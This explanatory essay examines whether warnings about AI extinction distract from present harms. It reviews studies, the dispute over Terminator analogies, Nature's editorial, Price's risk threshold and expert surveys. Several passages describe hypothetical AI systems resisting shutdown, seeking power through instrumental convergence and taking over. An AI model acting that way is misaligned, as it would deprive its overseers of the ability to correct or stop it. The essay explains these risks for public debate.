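These experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop worrying about bias or misinformation. They do not show what happens to people who hear such warnings for years, or who watch a film instead of reading a few headlines. Separate ratings are also an imperfect measure of distraction, because a person can rate two dangers as equally serious and still spend all their time discussing one of them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

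### Do they distract governments?

Governments, funders and newsrooms could turn away from present harms even if the public still cared about them. Hoes and Gilardi did not test this institutional version of the hypothesis, which many critics care about more than the effect on public opinion.

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) describe a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers document and the dangers governments discuss. They reviewed 167 papers on foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and sorted the risks into 14 categories. The papers covered problems ranging from discrimination and privacy violations to the exploitation of workers and natural resources. They argue that the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI instead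 gave priority to speculative catastrophes.

The review shows what worried researchers, but it covered only academic work. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues did not measure in the same way how much attention the summit or the G7 gave to each kind of risk. Even a well-measured gap in attention would not show that talk of extinction had caused it, because governments can neglect discrimination for many other reasons.

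In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which reports on automated decision-making in Europe, argues that AI companies have a motive for encouraging frightening stories. He writes that tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by calling for more research, whereas AI executives draw attention to future dangers, using images from *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. In his view, this makes present harms look small and lets the companies argue that only they can control what they have built. He points out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction in September 2023, praised the industry's voluntary rules moments later, and within months pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. These events fit his argument, but they do not show that the warning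 changed her policy.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case against the institutional version in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Most of them are academic philosophers, and Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. They break the argument into four supposed effects of existential-risk talk: more hype and investment, executives who dominate policy discussions, companies that steer attention to the future, and politicians who legislate for future AI instead of today's. For each, they ask whether it is happening, whether existential-risk talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

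Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains this better. Executives are prominent in policy debates, but powerful industries usually are, and tobacco and energy companies typically played down the risks of their products. Kayser-Bril later used the same contrast to argue that the AI industry had found a new trick. Swoboda and colleagues think that deliberately steering attention to future dangers would be risky for a company, since frightened politicians are likely to regulate more. They also find little sign that companies consistently do this. For example, when Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, Google's chief executive called them unacceptable and the company took the feature offline.

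They point to legislation in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. They accept that the UK summit emphasised existential risk, but think this is natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits concentrate on global warming rather than local air pollution.

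In these examples, governments went on dealing with present harms, which refutes the strongest version of the claim, but they might have done more if nobody had been talking about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible, because the two kinds of risk sometimes require different work. For instance, removing biased material from training data may do little to prevent a catastrophe.

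At least one prominent critic, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, has changed his mind about the distraction argument. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his response to Hoes and Gilardi's paper, in which he wrote that he had come to think he was wrong more than a year earlier. In his view, campaigners on existential risk and campaigners on present harms have often benefited from each other's work since Biden's order, though they are generally unwilling to cooperate. The post itself makes the opposite complaint, that hostility to "AI ethics" has made American politicians less willing to listen to warnings about extinction. It offers no data for this, and one commenter points out that Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion does not cover distraction in that direction.

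## Where do people who warn of existential risk agree and disagree?

Many of the researchers, writers and campaigners who warn the public that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe dislike pictures of the Terminator as much as their critics do. They worry that killer robots misrepresent a danger they believe is real. Cave and colleagues have a different worry, that the robots draw attention away from biased algorithms.

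### Why they object to the pictures

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers to warn about advanced AI, complained in a 2018 interview with the podcaster Sam Harris about journalists "who insist on putting a picture of the Terminator on every single article". He said nobody sensible on his side of the argument thinks computers will spontaneously start wanting to hurt people. In 2021 the journalist Kelsey Piper told the podcast The Weeds that science fiction had damaged work on AI risk, because people who picture robots with a deep loathing for humanity will find the subject ridiculous. Both remarks appear in a 2022 essay by skluug, a pseudonymous writer who takes the risk seriously but thinks Piper and Yudkowsky are wrong about the films.

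People who warn of existential risk think an AI could be dangerous without hating anyone. Suppose engineers build a system that plans better than people do, but give it a goal that does not quite match what the engineers want. Whatever its goal, the system will probably achieve more of it if nobody can switch it off and if it controls more money, computers or weapons. It therefore has a reason to stop people from getting in its way. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, because systems with very different final goals would tend to converge on the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation.

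### The case for the Terminator comparison

Some people explain AI risk by comparing it to Skynet in the *Terminator* films. skluug thinks the comparison is broadly accurate because Skynet, like the AI that people warn about, does not hate anybody. In the first film, it attacks because it sees all people as a threat. In the second, it fights back when its operators panic and try to shut it down. skluug suspects that critics are confusing *The Terminator* with *The Matrix*, in which a machine makes a speech calling humanity a plague.

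Matthew Yglesias, who had interviewed Piper for the podcast, agreed in *The case for Terminator analogies* (2022), in his newsletter Slow Boring. He would tell people to forget the android with the shotgun and think about the nuclear war that Skynet starts offscreen. He reads the first two films as showing slightly different failures. In the first, Skynet has instructions to eliminate threats and applies them to everyone. In the second, people do threaten Skynet, and it cannot achieve its goals if they destroy it. Yglesias also likes the politics of the third film, in which Skynet is still created, only later, even though the heroine of the second film destroyed the research behind it. He attributes this to armed forces that will not stop developing weapons while their rivals continue.

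Both writers hoped to make use of the films' popularity. skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who said that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* coincided with political support for defending the Earth against asteroids. But astronomers had also just watched a comet hit Jupiter, and Ord was not optimistic about repeating the success with other risks. Yglesias also makes a weaker argument in Slow Boring. He points out that the films annoy AI researchers who dismiss the danger, and concludes that researchers who fear it should embrace them. This does not follow, because a film can annoy sceptics by being wrong about AI, and such a film will also mislead the people it wins over.

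Some readers who shared skluug's worries replied that the Terminator comparison would put off the people who matter most. Engineers and policymakers have to decide quickly which ideas deserve their time, and they may assume that anyone who mentions the Terminator got the idea from a film. Other readers objected that the films locate the danger in robot bodies and show people winning battles against them, when people might never get the chance to fight a much more intelligent opponent. The essay had partly addressed this by saying that the real risk might be "worse than Terminator". Its author later accepted that the essay should have discussed the robots, and that it was too idealistic to call people dishonest for rejecting the comparison.

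Neither side had tested how audiences react. One reader reported that the comparison made the risk feel more real to people, and that they easily set aside the time travel. The American experiment with pictures of film villains measured the general public's support for AI, so it could not show whether an engineer or a minister would stop listening.

The comparison is also less necessary for getting attention than it was in 2022. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, helped bring the debate to millions of people in September 2026. Many had not known that leading researchers routinely give numerical estimates of the risk of human extinction.

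### Exaggerated compared with what?

People who agree that the pictures are misleading can still disagree about whether the public is too afraid. Whether a fear seems exaggerated depends on how large one thinks the risk is, and existential-risk communicators and their critics disagree about that.

The survey's Uprising statement, which worried 45% of respondents, describes computers becoming "more powerful than us". It mentions neither robots nor violence, and many researchers would treat it as a forecast. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, gave a lecture series in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" as humans do today, and anybody who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the American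 military. Except for the mention of goals, his definition is close to a longer version of the survey's statement.

Cave and colleagues do not clearly call Uprising extreme either. They consider four narratives extreme but name only two, living forever and the perfect friend. The low scores they mention imply that the other two are Inhumanity and Alienation. They also accept that whether a narrative is extreme depends on one's standpoint, so anyone who wants to call worry about Uprising exaggerated needs an estimate of the risk from another source.

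In May 2023, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton spoke publicly about the technology's dangers, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote that it was important to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". They wanted people to focus on harms that experts had been warning about for years.

### Nature's editorial

The following month, the journal *Nature* took a similar position in its editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors had two main objections to talk of doomsday. The first was that describing AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build and control it. They argued that this helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation, and noted that an arms race in military AI had already begun. The second was that a narrow group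 of executives and technologists was dominating the conversation, leaving out other communities and researchers who study AI's effects on society.

The editors also wanted companies to test their systems before release and submit the data to independent regulators, as drug companies do with clinical trials. They wanted the coming British summit on AI safety to include people from communities at particular risk of harm. Much of this would also help against future dangers, since a regulator that can demand test results can ask about dangerous capabilities as well as bias.

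But besides asking for a fair share of attention, the editorial contrasts "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" with discussion of "actual risks", which implies that existential risk is not real. The editors give no estimate of its probability and no argument that it is negligible.

### Huw Price's reply

The philosopher Huw Price objected to that omission. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he sets out a rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He wrote an earlier version of the paper, *Nature and the Machines* (2023), with Matthew Connelly.

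The complaint about frightening stories and the warning about existential risk have come from overlapping groups of people. Price was academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where Cave and Dihal worked, from its launch in 2016 until October 2021, according to the centre's profile, *Huw Price*. He therefore held the post when "Scary Robots" came out. He also co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then the executive director of that institute, says in Trinity College, Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures* that the Leverhulme Centre was meant to build on the institute's work on the risks of high-level AI and place those risks in a broader context.

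In a 2019 article connecting the two sets of concerns, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn that technology can show "strong path dependence", so that decisions made now may heavily constrain people's later choices. Price quotes this warning to argue that societies should deal with short-term and long-term risks together.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, but the agency's engineers estimated it at about 1 in 100.

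Price suggests commercial aviation as a very rough guide to how much risk from AI would be acceptable. At about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight, and he regards this as an upper limit for a technology that could wipe out humanity. To meet this standard, sceptics would have to show that the risk is extremely small. Even someone who thinks the chance of extinction is only 1 in 10,000 has estimated a risk a thousand times higher than Price's limit.

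One objection to a bar this low is that anybody could demand action by describing a terrible enough disaster, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny, and that leading figures in the field are among those raising the alarm. That is a good reason to investigate, but it relies on the experts' estimates, which are themselves disputed. His rule also doesn't cover how much money to spend or how to talk to the public. Price says he is not taking a side on how dangerous AI is.

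Price also leaves the editorial's first objection largely unanswered. When he quotes the passage about an all-powerful machine, he replaces the words about competition between nations with an ellipsis and treats the rest as an attack on scientists' motives. The omitted point matters to his own argument, which cites the philosopher Heather Douglas's explanation that emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is much worse. If alarm about AI makes governments race to build it, a false alarm could do great harm, and even a justified alarm could make the catastrophe more likely. *Nature* offered no evidence that warnings have this effect, but anyone who accepts Price's rule should want to know whether they do.

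The mathematician Timothy Gowers reached a conclusion close to Price's without being especially alarmed. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he ought to be, and the stakes were high enough that he wanted many people to think about the risk. He notes that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation, which is 0.001 times the world's population. It is hard to know whether a group of mathematicians can reduce it by that much.

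### What experts think now

In 2018 the Royal Society report could still treat much of this as decades or centuries away. Experts surveyed in 2025 gave substantial probabilities to disasters before the end of the decade.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing each other's reasons. Experts rated the severity of the risks they knew about, first assuming governments and companies carried on as usual, then assuming they took practical, cost-effective precautions. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 for five of the risks.

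| Risk | Business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals people did not intend | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These are probabilities of catastrophe, not extinction. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so an economic disaster that killed nobody could qualify. Forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, about 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues also cite a tournament whose forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

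Many of the experts were more worried about people misusing AI than about AI escaping control. When they picked their top three concerns from the whole list, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% the concentration of power, and 22.1% disinformation and influence. No risk was picked by close to a majority. False or misleading information, which critics of existential-risk talk often list as a neglected present harm, was among the five most severe risks, with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe.

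Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI researchers and engineers, in which 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which is consistent if they think the risk is small but too serious to ignore. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so the percentages may not represent AI experts as a whole.

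The respondents were divided over the mechanism that Yudkowsky and Piper had in mind. About half (51%) expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, while 35% thought people could always switch off a system that behaved badly. Most (63%) had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. The least concerned respondents also knew the least about such ideas. Field infers that explaining the concepts should come first, but the lack of concern could instead be why these respondents knew less, because people who don't find a danger plausible have little reason to learn its vocabulary.

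Three of the five experts interviewed for The Conversation's 2025 article *Does AI pose an existential risk?* said no. One of them, the ethicist Simon Coghlan, said that the intelligence of generative AI was "seriously limited" and that there was little evidence of a devastating superintelligence arriving soon. His claim about generative AI's limits has become harder to defend. In 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. Gowers reports that Tsimerman was very worried about extinction and also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed.

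The warnings have become more urgent. In 2025 Hinton put the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10–20%. *'Sock puppets'* (Shivaune Field, 2026) reports that at the Toronto lectures in November 2026 he said superintelligence was closer than expected and nobody knew how to keep it under control. Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and put the risk for the following year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover, but a takeover is a different event from extinction, so his figure can't be compared directly with Hinton's.

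The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, considers it effectively zero. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction while others include lesser disasters. This disagreement makes any single estimate unreliable, and makes it hard to call a member of the public irrational for being worried.

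In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball still blames the industry for the alarm, and describes extinction by AI as a story that the industry has imposed and that people should challenge. Christiano does not fit this view easily. He had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation when he gave the lectures, but Constantin quotes him as saying of AI companies' work on algorithms that "they should stop that right now".

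Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, now start from the companies' own warnings and argue that the public, which funds and fuels the technology, should demand more from these companies than promises of economic growth. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) argues that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks but need to understand the existential one before AI matches or surpasses human abilities, a proposal that people on both sides might accept.
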